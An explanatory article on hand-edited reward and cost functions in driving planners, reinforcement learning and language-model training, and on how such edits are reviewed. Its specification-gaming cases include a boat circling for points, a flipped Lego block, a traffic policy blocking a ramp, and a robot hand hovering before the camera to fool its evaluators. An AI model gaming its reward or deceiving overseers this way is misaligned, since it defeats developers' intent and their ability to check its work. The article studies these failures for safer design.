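# Manual changes to reward functions in safety-critical systems, and how they are reviewed

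## What an objective function is and how developers change it

An objective function is a formula whose value a computer system is designed to maximize or minimize. Developers use one to specify what a learning or planning system should pursue. For a self-driving car, the formula might add points for progress towards the destination and subtract points for collisions, hard braking and straying from the lane. The developers decide how many points each of these is worth, often by trial and error, picking some values, watching the system run, then changing a value and watching again. Such a change can take a minute to type, but where the system drives a car or doses a drug, it can put people at risk, because the formula applies in every situation the system meets and the developers have watched only some of them.

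Objective functions take two main forms, reward functions and cost functions. A reward function scores what a learning system does, and training adjusts the system to raise that score. Engineers call this reinforcement learning. It produces a policy, the rule by which the system chooses its actions, which today is usually a neural network. A planner is a program that generates several possible actions, uses a cost function to compute the cost of each, and chooses the one with the lowest cost. The two forms differ little mathematically, since a reward with a minus sign in front of it is a cost.

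Most objective functions are weighted sums. Each term measures one thing, and its weight sets how much that thing counts relative to the others. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists safety, goal completion, comfort and rule compliance among the priorities that the terms represent in driving research. Developers can rarely measure such things directly, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a recommender system whose engineers care about users' well-being but use clicks or viewing time as the proxy.

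### A driving reward in numbers

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), mostly from the University of Freiburg and Bosch, built a benchmark (a standard set of tests) for simulated driving. They trained two networks of identical design, changing only the reward, which was "simple" for one and "complex" for the other. Their paper, *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, gives both rewards in full.

| What the coefficient governs | Simple | Complex |
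|---|---|---|
| Speed below which reaching the goal counts | 100 | 100 |
| Distance from the goal that counts as reaching it (metres) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Penalty for a collision | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Penalty for leaving the road | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Penalty for harsh acceleration, braking or cornering | 0 | 0.05 |
| Heading in line with the lane | 0 | 0.025 |
| Extra penalty for speed against the lane's direction | 0 | 1.0 |
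| Keeping to the centre of the lane | 0 | 0.0038 |
| Preferred offset from the centre | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for moving forward | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Penalty for reversing | 0 | 0.005 |
| Small penalty per time step on the move | 0 | 0.000025 |

Reaching the goal earns 1 point in both versions. A collision deducts the coefficient in the table plus a tenth of the car's speed in metres per second, so a crash at 10 m/s deducts 4 points under the complex reward. A term's importance depends on how often it applies as well as on its coefficient. A collision happens once and ends the run, whereas the comfort penalty of 0.05 applies at every time step, ten times a second, for each limit that the car exceeds (3 m/s² of acceleration in either direction, for instance). Two seconds of continuous hard cornering therefore cancel the point for reaching the goal, and eight seconds deduct as much as the crash.

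The behaviour of the trained networks reflects what the rewards contain. In the benchmark's more difficult scenes, where a standard rule-based driver model controlled the surrounding cars, the network trained on the simple reward reached its goal 80% of the time, against 25% for a cautious rule-based planner. It scored 28 out of 100 on comfort, which the simple reward has no term for, while the planner scored 91. Both networks rarely crashed in traffic made up of copies of themselves but crashed far more often among other kinds of driver, and the gap was wider for the complex reward, despite its extra terms. Neither reward has a term for traffic lights or stop signs, which the simulator does not yet include.

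### Where an edit takes effect

A reward function affects a policy only during training. Distelzweig and colleagues trained each network for a hundred billion simulated steps, which took about 20 hours on eight graphics processors. Once training ends, the car needs only the policy. If a developer then raises the comfort penalty from 0.05 to 0.1, the car drives exactly as before until the policy is retrained. Retraining makes millions of small adjustments to the network, which nobody can trace by reading the formula. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) points out that a policy's parameters, its stored data and its environment all shape one another as it learns, which makes it hard to work back from a failure to its cause.

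A planner's cost function, by contrast, runs in the vehicle. The planner generates candidate paths, scores them and follows the best one, then repeats the process a fraction of a second later. If a developer changes a weight, the next decision uses the new value. This makes tuning much faster and the effect of a single edit easier to isolate. A software update can also change how a whole fleet drives without any retraining.

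Distelzweig and colleagues combine both arrangements in one planner. A rule-based component proposes 15 paths and scores them. If every path would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress, the planner turns to the trained policy, takes its eight most probable actions and simulates each for one second. It then picks among the results using its own score, which weights comfort at 0.2, lane alignment at 0.5 and lane centring at 0.3. A change to any of these weights applies from the planner's next choice, whereas a change to the collision penalty in the training reward has no effect until someone retrains the policy. Unlike the reward, the score multiplies its weighted sum by zero if the car causes a crash or leaves the road, so a smooth ride cannot make up for a collision, as it could in a plain sum with certain weights.

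Some recent systems fall in between. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy on a weighted sum of reward terms. They drew new random weights for every simulated car at the start of each run and gave those weights to the policy as an input. The network learns a range of driving styles, and a developer can later choose one by entering a set of weights, without retraining. Distelzweig and colleagues also trained such a policy and fixed three settings: aggressive, normal and cautious. The cautious setting had the same collision penalty as the normal one, twice the comfort penalty and a much lower speed at the goal, yet it collided slightly more often than the normal one. The researchers attribute this to hesitation in dense traffic, which can provoke dangerous encounters, but they did not test that explanation. Whatever the cause,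 the result is a reason not to judge an edit by its label.

### Kinds of edit

An objective edit is any change to an objective's terms, weights, signs, thresholds or data sources. The simplest edit is to change a weight. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) presents the ease of adjusting weights and terms for different driving scenarios as an advantage of its modular reward. The effects of such adjustments vary. Pan and colleagues trained policies in simulated traffic on deliberately faulty versions of the true aim, which was short commutes with little acceleration and few unnecessary manoeuvres. Setting the penalty on lane changes too low did harm, but setting the penalty on acceleration too low did not.

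Developers also add terms, delete them or swap one for another. Adding a term to speed up learning, rather than to express a new aim, is called reward shaping. A swap can look harmless because both quantities seem to measure the same thing. In another of the traffic simulations, Pan and colleagues replaced average commute time with average speed on a road where a controlled car had to merge onto a highway. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp permanently, because the many cars on the highway then never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but also the average commute time, since the passengers in the stopped car never arrived.

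A change of sign turns a penalty into a reward, so one missing minus sign in the code can reverse an agent's behavior. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives a very simple example, in which an agent moves along a line and its reward is its position multiplied by a number c. The best policy is to go right if c is positive and left if c is negative.

Thresholds, such as the 3 m/s² comfort limit and the 2-metre radius around the goal, determine when a term applies. A weight can also have a threshold built into it. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained driving policies in simulation on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to put them into a real car. Their penalty for hitting another vehicle is a coefficient between 0 and 1, multiplied by a factor that grows with speed. If the coefficient is 0.5 or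 more, the collision also ends the car's run, so the car can collect no further reward. Raising the coefficient from 0.49 to 0.51 increases the penalty for a crash at 10 m/s only from 0.98 to 1.02, but it also makes collisions with other vehicles end the run.

Developers usually train language models on several reward signals at once, for example one score for correct answers and another for safety, each from its own program or model. They can also edit the objective by adding a signal, or by replacing the data or model behind an existing one, without changing the rest of the formula.

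Finally, an edit can narrow the scope of a term, so that it measures the right thing in too few places. Pan and colleagues imagine a city that monitors traffic speed only on its highways because monitoring it everywhere is too expensive. A system that optimizes only highway speed can push congestion onto local streets, where speed is not measured.

Some changes have similar effects but leave the formula alone. Lambert and colleagues mention changes to the planning horizon, which is how far ahead the system plans. "Minimise travel time" produces different driving when the task is to stay in a lane than when it is to cross a city. They also mention the information that designers leave out. For example, a car whose sensors detect only the road surface shifts part of the burden of safety onto pedestrians. A review that compares the old and new formulas would find no difference in either case.

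### Objectives and instructions

Objectives and instructions both direct a language model's behavior, but at different stages. Developers use an objective during training to shape how the policy responds to any input. An instruction, such as the system prompt a developer places before the user's conversation, is input to the policy after training.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) discusses a method from Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) whose reward formula includes both a length set by the user and a penalty set by the developer. The model earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses 0.0003 points for every token (a word or piece of a word) by which its reasoning misses the length requested in the prompt, so a miss of 1,000 tokens loses 0.3 points. A user who asks for 2,000 tokens instead of 500 is giving a new instruction, which the same model can respond to immediately. A developer who changes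 the 0.0003 is making an objective edit, which requires retraining and may change how closely the model follows all users' length requests.

So how closely a model follows an instruction depends in part on the objective it was trained on. Xu reproduces figures from Fu and colleagues (2025), who studied models that developers had trained with a reward only for correct answers. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, went from 14% to 28% correct on mathematics problems, but the share of its answers that obeyed every constraint in the prompt fell from 16% to 10%. A careless system prompt can also do a lot of damage, but changing one does not change the objective, so the term "objective edit" does not cover it.

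### A parked van and a cyclist

An invented example shows how a weight affects a car's behaviour. The car's planner can wait behind an obstacle or pass it, and it chooses the option with the lower penalty. For a parked van, the penalty is 30 for waiting and 4 + 0.5w for passing, where w is the weight on driving close to other things. For a cyclist, the penalty is 20 for waiting and 3 + 0.3w for passing.

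| w | Passing the van (waiting costs 30) | Result | Passing the cyclist (waiting costs 20) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 34 | waits | 21 | waits |
| 55 | 31.5 | waits | 19.5 | passes |
| 50 | 29 | passes | 18 | passes |

Suppose the developer starts with w at 60 and wants the car to stop getting stuck behind parked vans. She lowers w to 55 and watches the car approach a van. It waits as before, so as far as she can tell, the edit did nothing. She lowers w to 50, the car passes the van, and she is satisfied. But the car's behaviour towards cyclists had already changed at 55, while she was watching how it handled the van. Passing the cyclist may be perfectly safe at that spot, but she can't know, because she never saw it happen.

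The car's choice changes at w = 52 in the van situation and at about w = 56.7 in the cyclist situation. Lowering w from 57 to 56 therefore changes what the car does, while lowering it from 51 to 10 changes nothing in these two situations. A small edit can have a larger effect than a big one because an edit changes the car's choice only if it moves w past a value where two options score the same. A real planner has many such values, at least one for each kind of situation it can meet. Similarly, most changes to c don't affect the agent on a line, but a tiny change that takes c across zero reverses its direction.

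Xu proves a similar result for trained policies. The value of an action is the total reward a system can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards, with rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1 for each step into the future. If an edit changes the reward by at most d, no value can change by more than d/(1 − γ). Changes in value are therefore limited in proportion to the size of the edit, but the choice of action can still change abruptly. When two actions are tied for best, Xu constructs an arbitrarily small change in the reward that makes one of them the only best action, so a policy that had picked the other must switch. Where a single action stays best for all nearby rewards, a small enough edit cannot cause such a switch. Ties are common in language models because many different texts lead to the same correct answer and earn the same score.

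If training also rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its choices, its action probabilities shift gradually when the reward is edited. Xu limits the shift to d divided by 2α(1 − γ), where d is the size of the edit and α sets the amount of randomness. The limit is weak unless α is large. With γ at 0.99 and α at 0.01, the formula allows a complete change of behaviour after an edit of only 0.0002. A larger α tightens the limit, but the policy then more often chooses an action other than the best one it knows.

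The evidence is mixed on how often real edits cross such a line. Xu trained two versions of a large model on three reward signals, with a "slight modification" to the safety signal as the only difference, and found substantial shifts across a range of safety and human-value tests. But Xu does not say how slight the modification was, and notes that chance variation in training also makes runs differ. By contrast, *Driving is a Game* (2025) reports that varying the weights in its driving planner had only a minor effect on a set of difficult test scenarios. Removing whole terms did more harm, above all the term for progress. These results describe performance over the whole set, however, and an average can hold steady while the car starts to do something new in a few scenes. The developer in the van example could also have reported a minor effect if her test set had contained five hundred vans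 and two cyclists.

### Edits without review, edits with a poor review, and objectives that were never right

When a system with a hand-written objective does something dangerous, the fault can have entered in three ways, each of which calls for a different remedy. One is an unreviewed edit, an objective edit that goes into use without an independent check of its effects on safety. If the developer above lowers w, watches the van and sends the new value out to the fleet, she has made an unreviewed edit. It counts as unreviewed even if the car never harms a cyclist, because the term describes only how the change went into use. A rule that someone else must check every edit would have applied to her.

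Now suppose the company has such a rule. A colleague who took no part in the tuning replays the new weight on recorded encounters with parked vehicles, finds nothing wrong and approves the change. The recordings contain no cyclists, so the colleague misses the fault. The rule alone is not enough to catch it; the colleague also needs a broader set of recordings, or some method of finding the situations in which the car's choice has changed.

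An objective can also be wrong from the start, leaving no edit to check. For example, the reward for the driving policies meant for Tartu subtracts points when a car crosses the stop line at a red light, but on the map that line spans only the lane leading into the junction. Some of the cars learned to run the light without a penalty by driving around the end of the line in the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues examined 110 red-light violations by one of their policies in an outside benchmark and attributed about 16% to this maneuver. Most of the others arose because the benchmark defined a violation differently than they did.

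The researchers deliberately left out any penalty for driving over the lines at stop signs and yield signs, because the map does not distinguish the two and yield signs are far more common in Tartu. In the benchmark, the policy regularly ran stop signs. In 62% of the 117 violations they watched, the car had no other vehicle to give way to; in 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. Whether this makes the objective wrong depends on where the car will drive. Moving the policy to a city full of stop signs would not trigger a procedure that starts only when somebody edits the objective, because the formula would stay the same.

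## Hand-written rewards in early research, 1998–2017

In the late 1990s, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm of the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen taught a computer program to ride a simulated bicycle. With one of the rewards they tried, the program learned to ride in circles. A theorem that other researchers published a year later explains why, and identifies a kind of added reward that cannot have this effect.

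*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes a program that first learned to balance a bicycle. At each time step, the program received the bicycle's tilt, the tilt's rate of change, and the position and speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean. The only reward was a penalty for falling over. On average, the program fell about 500 times before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

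Randløv thought it a great practical advantage of reinforcement learning that the trainer doesn't need to know the right action in any situation, only which states are good and which to avoid. Those states are easy to specify for balancing a bicycle, because the bicycle has either fallen over or not.

A program learning to ride a bicycle rarely reaches a distant goal by riding at random, so a reward only for arriving gives it little to learn from. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) therefore also rewarded progress along the way. In their first experiments, the program earned a reward for riding towards the goal but received no penalty for riding away from it, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016)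 quotes the passage in which the two researchers recognised that their reward function had rewarded this circling.

Suppose a bicycle earns 1 point for every metre it moves closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. If it rides 10 metres towards the goal and 10 metres back, it ends where it started with 10 points, and it can do the same again. If it circles the start at a radius of 20 metres, each lap takes it 40 metres closer to the goal and then 40 metres further away, so a lap earns 40 points. That is about 0.32 points per metre ridden, compared with 1 for riding straight to the goal, but the straight ride stops earning points when the bicycle arrives. If the goal is a kilometre away, the straight ride earns 1,000 points for progress, and the circling bicycle passes that total on its 26th lap. Discounting future rewards reduces the advantage of circling, and a strong enough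 discount reverses it.

### Which added rewards are safe

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which rewards a developer can add without changing the best policy. Their method gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. Any function of the state will do. For the bicycle, a natural choice is minus the distance to the goal in metres, which rises as the bicycle approaches. Whenever the system moves from a state s to a state s′, the developer adds this to the task reward:

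F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. The theorem is that a policy is optimal for the task reward plus F exactly when it is optimal for the task reward alone.

To prove it, take any ride through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the extra rewards with their discounts:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these terms cancel. The γ²Φ(s₂) terms in the second and third brackets cancel in the same way, and so on. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks towards zero as the ride goes on, which leaves −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the ride began, which the policy does not influence. All policies from the same start therefore gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. This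 holds even when chance affects the ride, because the sum is the same for every ride from that start.

Without discounting (γ = 1), later rewards do not shrink. Klassen adds the condition that every policy must eventually reach an end state where rewards stop. The shaping rewards then sum to the potential of the end state minus that of the start state, which is again the same for every policy.

Without discounting, the loop of 10 metres out and 10 metres back now earns nothing:

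| Part of the loop | Reward for approaching only | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres away from the goal | 0 | −10 |
| 10 metres back | +10 | +10 |
| Whole loop | +10 | 0 |

With discounting, the added rewards for a single loop can still sum to more than zero. If the bicycle starts 100 metres from the goal and γ is 0.99 per metre, they come to about 18 points. But circling has no advantage, because a bicycle that circles forever collects 100 points of added reward in total, the same as one that rides straight to the goal.

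Klassen gives a smaller example that includes a task reward. Four positions lie in a row, with the goal beyond the last. The agent loses 1 point for each step, except the step into the goal, which earns 100. To speed up learning, the developer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent gains a point each time it goes forward and back, and it can do so indefinitely. If the developer instead gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still earns 2 points but a step back loses 4. Going forward and back then loses 2 points, as it did before the developer added anything.

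Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward without this form makes a different policy optimal in at least one environment. Such a reward may still be harmless in the developer's environment, but she would need to know more about that environment to be sure. The other safe change they identify is multiplying the whole reward by a positive number.

### Edits outside the theorem

Most edits to a reward function are not potential-based. For example, a developer might double a car's penalty for harsh braking. Without discounting, a potential-based reward adds up to zero over any route that ends in the state where it began, but the extra penalty adds up to a negative number if the route includes harsh braking, so this edit is not potential-based. It could well be an improvement, and the developer may intend it to change the best policy, but the theorem does not guarantee anything about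 what else will change.

The theorem also does not protect against errors in the task reward. It guarantees that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the task reward, even when that reward is wrong. If the reward for a driving policy omits stop signs, shaping will speed up learning a policy that ignores them.

The later theoretical paper *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls two rewards unhackable if no change of policy can raise one while lowering the other. It proves that, except for pairs that rank all policies identically, two rewards can be unhackable over all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random) only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. Useful unhackable pairs do exist for a limited set of policies. A developer who edits a task reward therefore has to know something about which policies training can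 produce, and the reward formula alone does not contain that information.

The theorem also concerns the policies themselves, not the process of finding them. Since every policy's total shifts by the same amount, a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. But training stops after a limited time, and the added reward can affect how far it has got by then. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) studies learners that keep a table of estimates of how much reward each action will lead to. It proves that adding a potential-based reward has the same effect on such a learner as adding the potentials to its starting estimates. If those estimates are too low, the time to reach the goal even once may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, whereas with optimistic estimates and an environment without randomness it grows only polynomially.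 A badly chosen potential can therefore leave a developer with a poor policy when training stops, even though the optimal policy has not changed.

A good potential has the opposite effect. The ideal potential equals the highest total reward obtainable from each state, but a developer who already knew those totals would have little need for training. Ng and colleagues used a rough estimate in a simulated grid where each step cost 1 point and an attempted move succeeded 80% of the time. Their potential was minus the number of steps to the goal, divided by 0.8. The advantage may be smaller in more complicated systems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared the method with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found only a marginal gain in learning speed. But the potential-based terms were much more robust to changes of scale, which is useful when developers tune weights by hand.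 Not all developers adopted the method, and reviewers in the 2020s still found unsafe shaping in published driving rewards.

### A boat race and a Lego block

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would understand the aim as finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress. OpenAI used those points as the reward, assuming that a high score would reflect success in the race.

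The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players. Anyone who looked only at the score would have concluded that the agent raced better than people, though the fault was obvious to anyone who watched the boat.

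*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a review by researchers at DeepMind, classifies the boat case differently. It treats the target points as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based, which would make the case similar to the bicycle. But the boat fits better among objectives that were wrong from the start. OpenAI took its reward from the game, whereas Randløv and Alstrøm wrote their reward for progress themselves. There was also no sound task reward under the target points for a potential-based addition to preserve.

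The same review describes a fault in a reward that researchers did write. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. According to Krakovna and colleagues, one reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. Lifting one block onto another is difficult, so the arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over, which put its bottom face on top.

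Krakovna and colleagues list two conditions the reward lacked: the block's top face should be above its bottom face, and its bottom face should line up with the top of the blue block. Both are obvious once someone has seen the block upside down. The project got past flipping, and the published work reports policies that robustly grasp and stack the blocks. Those results came from simulation, but Popov and colleagues hoped that researchers would soon be able to train such policies on real robots, where unexpected movements learned from the reward can break things.

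### A written reward as evidence of intent

A planner normally treats its reward as correct in every situation. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) proposed treating it instead as evidence of what the designer wants. The designer chose the reward because it seemed to work in the situations she had in mind, so it contains much more information about what she wants in those situations than in others. The method uses that information to estimate the true reward, which would express her preferences exactly.

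The method takes three inputs: the written reward, a model of the environment the designer had in mind, and the set of rewards she could have written. It also assumes, as the follow-up paper *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states, that a designer is likely to choose a reward if the resulting behaviour in the training environment is good by her true standards. The method then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each candidate is the true reward. It multiplies the candidate's initial probability by the chance that a designer who wanted it would have written the reward she did, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

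For example, the developer with the parked van watched only vans and chose a weight of 50 for driving close to things. With that weight, her formula scores passing the cyclist 2 points better than waiting. Suppose three candidates for what she really wants are equally likely at first. The figures are invented, except for the 2-point gain.

| What the developer may want | Chance that she would then write 50 | Probability once she has written 50 | True gain from passing the cyclist |
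|---|---|---|---|
| Pass vans, and treat cyclists the same way | 0.9 | 47% | +2 |
| Pass vans, but stay well back from cyclists | 0.9 | 47% | −100 |
| Wait behind both | 0.1 | 5% | −1 |

The written weight makes the third candidate unlikely, since a developer who wanted the car to wait behind vans would have seen that 50 was wrong. It doesn't show which of the first two is right, because both lead to the same behaviour around vans, and that was all she watched. Their rewards for passing the cyclist differ by 102 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the system avoid situations where its estimates of the reward vary this widely, so the car would wait, whereas an ordinary planner with the same written weight would pass.

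*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that in the original experiments the method reduced reward hacking, where a system collects a high reward without doing what its designers want. It also describes a procedure in which the system asks its user about the states where it is most uncertain. In the example, one question about cyclists would distinguish between the first two candidates.

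But inverse reward design would not have helped with the bicycle. It relies on the written reward producing good behaviour in the environment it was written for, and the first bicycle reward failed there. The method would have treated the circles as evidence that Randløv and Alstrøm wanted circles. The boat and Lego block rewards have the same problem. The method is a precaution for later, when the designer has already corrected the faults she can see and the system moves to a new environment.

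It also depends on someone supplying the right candidates. If the car's software records only the distance to the nearest object, without distinguishing a cyclist from a van, no reward built from that record can express the second row of the table. A car that waits whenever it is unsure may also wait very often, and the developer lowered the weight in the first place because her car kept getting stuck.

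The most practical lesson for a developer who changes weights by hand may be to record which situations she had in mind when she chose each weight. The method cannot work from the number 50 without this information, and a file of weights does not usually include it.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) still assumes the method's premise that a designer's true reward is too complex to write down exactly, so the system must optimise a proxy.

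### Seeing a fault and patching it

Much of the practical work of this period relied on the belief that if a reward was wrong, the designer would see the system do something strange, correct the reward and train again. Randløv and Alstrøm worked in this way. The circles appeared in their first experiments, and by the time they published, they reported that they had solved the problem. OpenAI's researchers were less confident. Besides careful design, they suggested having the agent imitate human players, collecting human judgements of its behaviour, and training it on many similar games so that it might infer the aim of a race. They warned that each of these could fail, but thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling.

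The belief was reasonable for these systems. A simulated bicycle can fall 500 times without hurting anyone, and a drawing of its route clearly shows it riding in circles. The boat and the robot arm each had one short task that a researcher could watch in full, and their faults appeared every time. A developer is much less likely to see a fault that appears only when a cyclist, a parked van and an oncoming lorry meet on a narrow street.

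Even evaluators who watch closely can miss a failure if they see it from only one angle. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that Christiano and colleagues trained in 2017 to grasp an object, using human judgements in place of a written reward. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. Training rewarded this behaviour because it looked right to the evaluators on the screen.

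By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples of systems that met an objective as written without achieving its purpose. The collection shows that researchers often catch such faults, but not what share they catch, because it leaves out the faults nobody noticed. Krakovna and colleagues also point out that a better learning algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a small mistake that a weaker one would miss. This happened in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, where only the larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. A developer can therefore correctly find nothing wrong with how one version of a system behaves, and then see the same reward fail with the next version.

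After patching a reward, a developer naturally looks most closely at the scene that prompted the change, as the developer in the van example did, and may miss what the patch altered elsewhere.

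## Four changes that went wrong in practice, 2016–2020

Between 2016 and 2020, small changes to hand-written rules went wrong at OpenAI, Facebook, Uber and Boeing. Only OpenAI and Facebook changed an objective function. OpenAI accidentally reversed the sign of a training reward, and Facebook set how many points each kind of response to a post earned.

Uber and Boeing set control rules, which make a machine act in a fixed way when a condition is met. Nobody trained a system to maximise them, so the theorems about rewards do not apply. The rules are still worth comparing with reward functions, because engineers chose a few numbers by hand that then applied in situations nobody had observed. Accident investigators have also described the checks on these rules in much more detail than companies usually publish about a reward function.

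The comparison with Facebook is loose for a different reason. A news feed can do harm, but it is not safety-critical in the engineering sense, because it does not control a machine and no regulator has to certify it before use.

### A reversed sign at OpenAI

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. Paid labellers read four continuations of each passage and picked the best. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores continuations by how much people would like them. They then trained GPT-2 to raise that score. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time.

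The score alone would not have been enough. In a test where an automatic classifier of product reviews stood in for the labellers, a model that pursued only the score wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original GPT-2:

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the score, π is the probability the model in training gives the text, and ρ is the probability the original model gave it. The weight β sets how much the drift counts. The original GPT-2 rarely writes gibberish, so ρ is tiny for gibberish, and a model that starts to write it receives a large penalty. The average of the logarithm is called the KL divergence, and the penalty is called the KL penalty. The labellers judged only the tone of the text, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

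The researchers reorganised their code without intending to change what it did, but introduced a bug that reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. If the bug had only reversed the whole of R, training would have maximised −r + β log(π/ρ). This would have rewarded the model both for text people disliked and for drifting away from natural language, and the result would have been gibberish. Ziegler and colleagues do not print the faulty code, but the result they describe fits only if the penalty changed sign twice, which left it correct. Training then maximised −r − β log(π/ρ), which favours text that people dislike and that the original model could plausibly have written.

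An example with invented figures shows the difference. Ziegler and colleagues give the best possible policy under the correct reward as the original probability of each continuation multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Reversing r changes the exponent to −r/β. Suppose β is 0.5 and only four continuations are possible.

| Continuation | Original probability | Score r | Correct reward | Only the score reversed | Score and penalty both reversed |
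|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A happy sentence | 20% | +2 | 93% | 0.1% | 0% |
| A neutral sentence | 79.9% | 0 | 7% | 21% | 0% |
| A sexually explicit sentence | 0.1% | −4 | almost 0% | 79% | 0% |
| Random characters | one in a billion | −4 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 100% |

Because the explicit sentence and the random characters have the same score, reversing only the score leaves the explicit sentence a million times more probable, as it was in the original model. Reversing both terms favors the rarest text because it is rare.

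The table includes an explicit sentence because of the labellers' instructions, which told them to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its tone was cheerful. The reward model therefore learned to give such text very low scores. Because the reward was reversed, training favoured the text with the lowest scores, and the language model soon wrote nothing but explicit text, however innocent the opening passage.

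The researchers were asleep while this happened and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller stop a training run, just as any worker in a Toyota factory can stop the production line by pulling the Andon cord. This implies that labellers could see the output during the run but had no way to stop it. Nobody outside the project was harmed, and the direct loss was one training run.

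A small regression test would have caught the bug. Before each run, the software could have computed R for one happy and one explicit sentence of similar probability, and stopped if the explicit one scored higher. The test would have to use R rather than the reward model's output, because the reward model was working correctly. A chart of the drift would probably have looked normal, because for this task the researchers' software adjusted β automatically to hold the drift near a fixed target.

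The same paper also describes a fault that no such test could find. The researchers trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 labels for each. The resulting models mostly copied, taking 71% of the sentences in their Reddit summaries and 98% of those in their news summaries straight from the source. Labellers still preferred these summaries to ones written by people in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and the researchers suspected that some labellers checked for copying as a quick way to check accuracy. The code worked as intended, but the objective was wrong from the start, or at least incomplete. However, the researchers judged 29 of 30 copied news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the original model.

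Ziegler and colleagues planned to stop collecting labels during training and collect them in batches instead, holding the reward model fixed while GPT-2 trained on it. One of their reasons was that a bug in any part of the combined system broke the whole run. Batches would make the reward easier to examine on its own, but would not ensure that anyone examined it.

### Facebook's points for reactions

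Facebook ranks posts in its news feed partly by how people are likely to respond to them. The company assigns points to each kind of response, and a post rises if it is predicted to collect many points. The point values became public in 2021, when former employee Frances Haugen disclosed a large set of internal documents to journalists and the US authorities.

Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Washington Post, 2021) that from 2017 Facebook's feed ranking counted an emoji reaction, such as "love", "haha" or "angry", as five likes. In January 2018 Facebook announced that the feed would favour what it called meaningful social interactions, above all between friends and family. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz (Wall Street Journal, 2021) described the point system behind that change: 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction or for resharing a post without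 adding text, and 30 for a substantial comment or reshare.

In a hypothetical example, a holiday photo gets 100 likes and 2 substantial comments for every thousand people who see it, while a post about a political scandal gets 10 likes, 20 angry reactions and 10 substantial comments. The photo earns 160 points and the scandal post earns 410, although the photo draws more than twice as many responses. The formula does not distinguish congratulatory comments from insulting ones.

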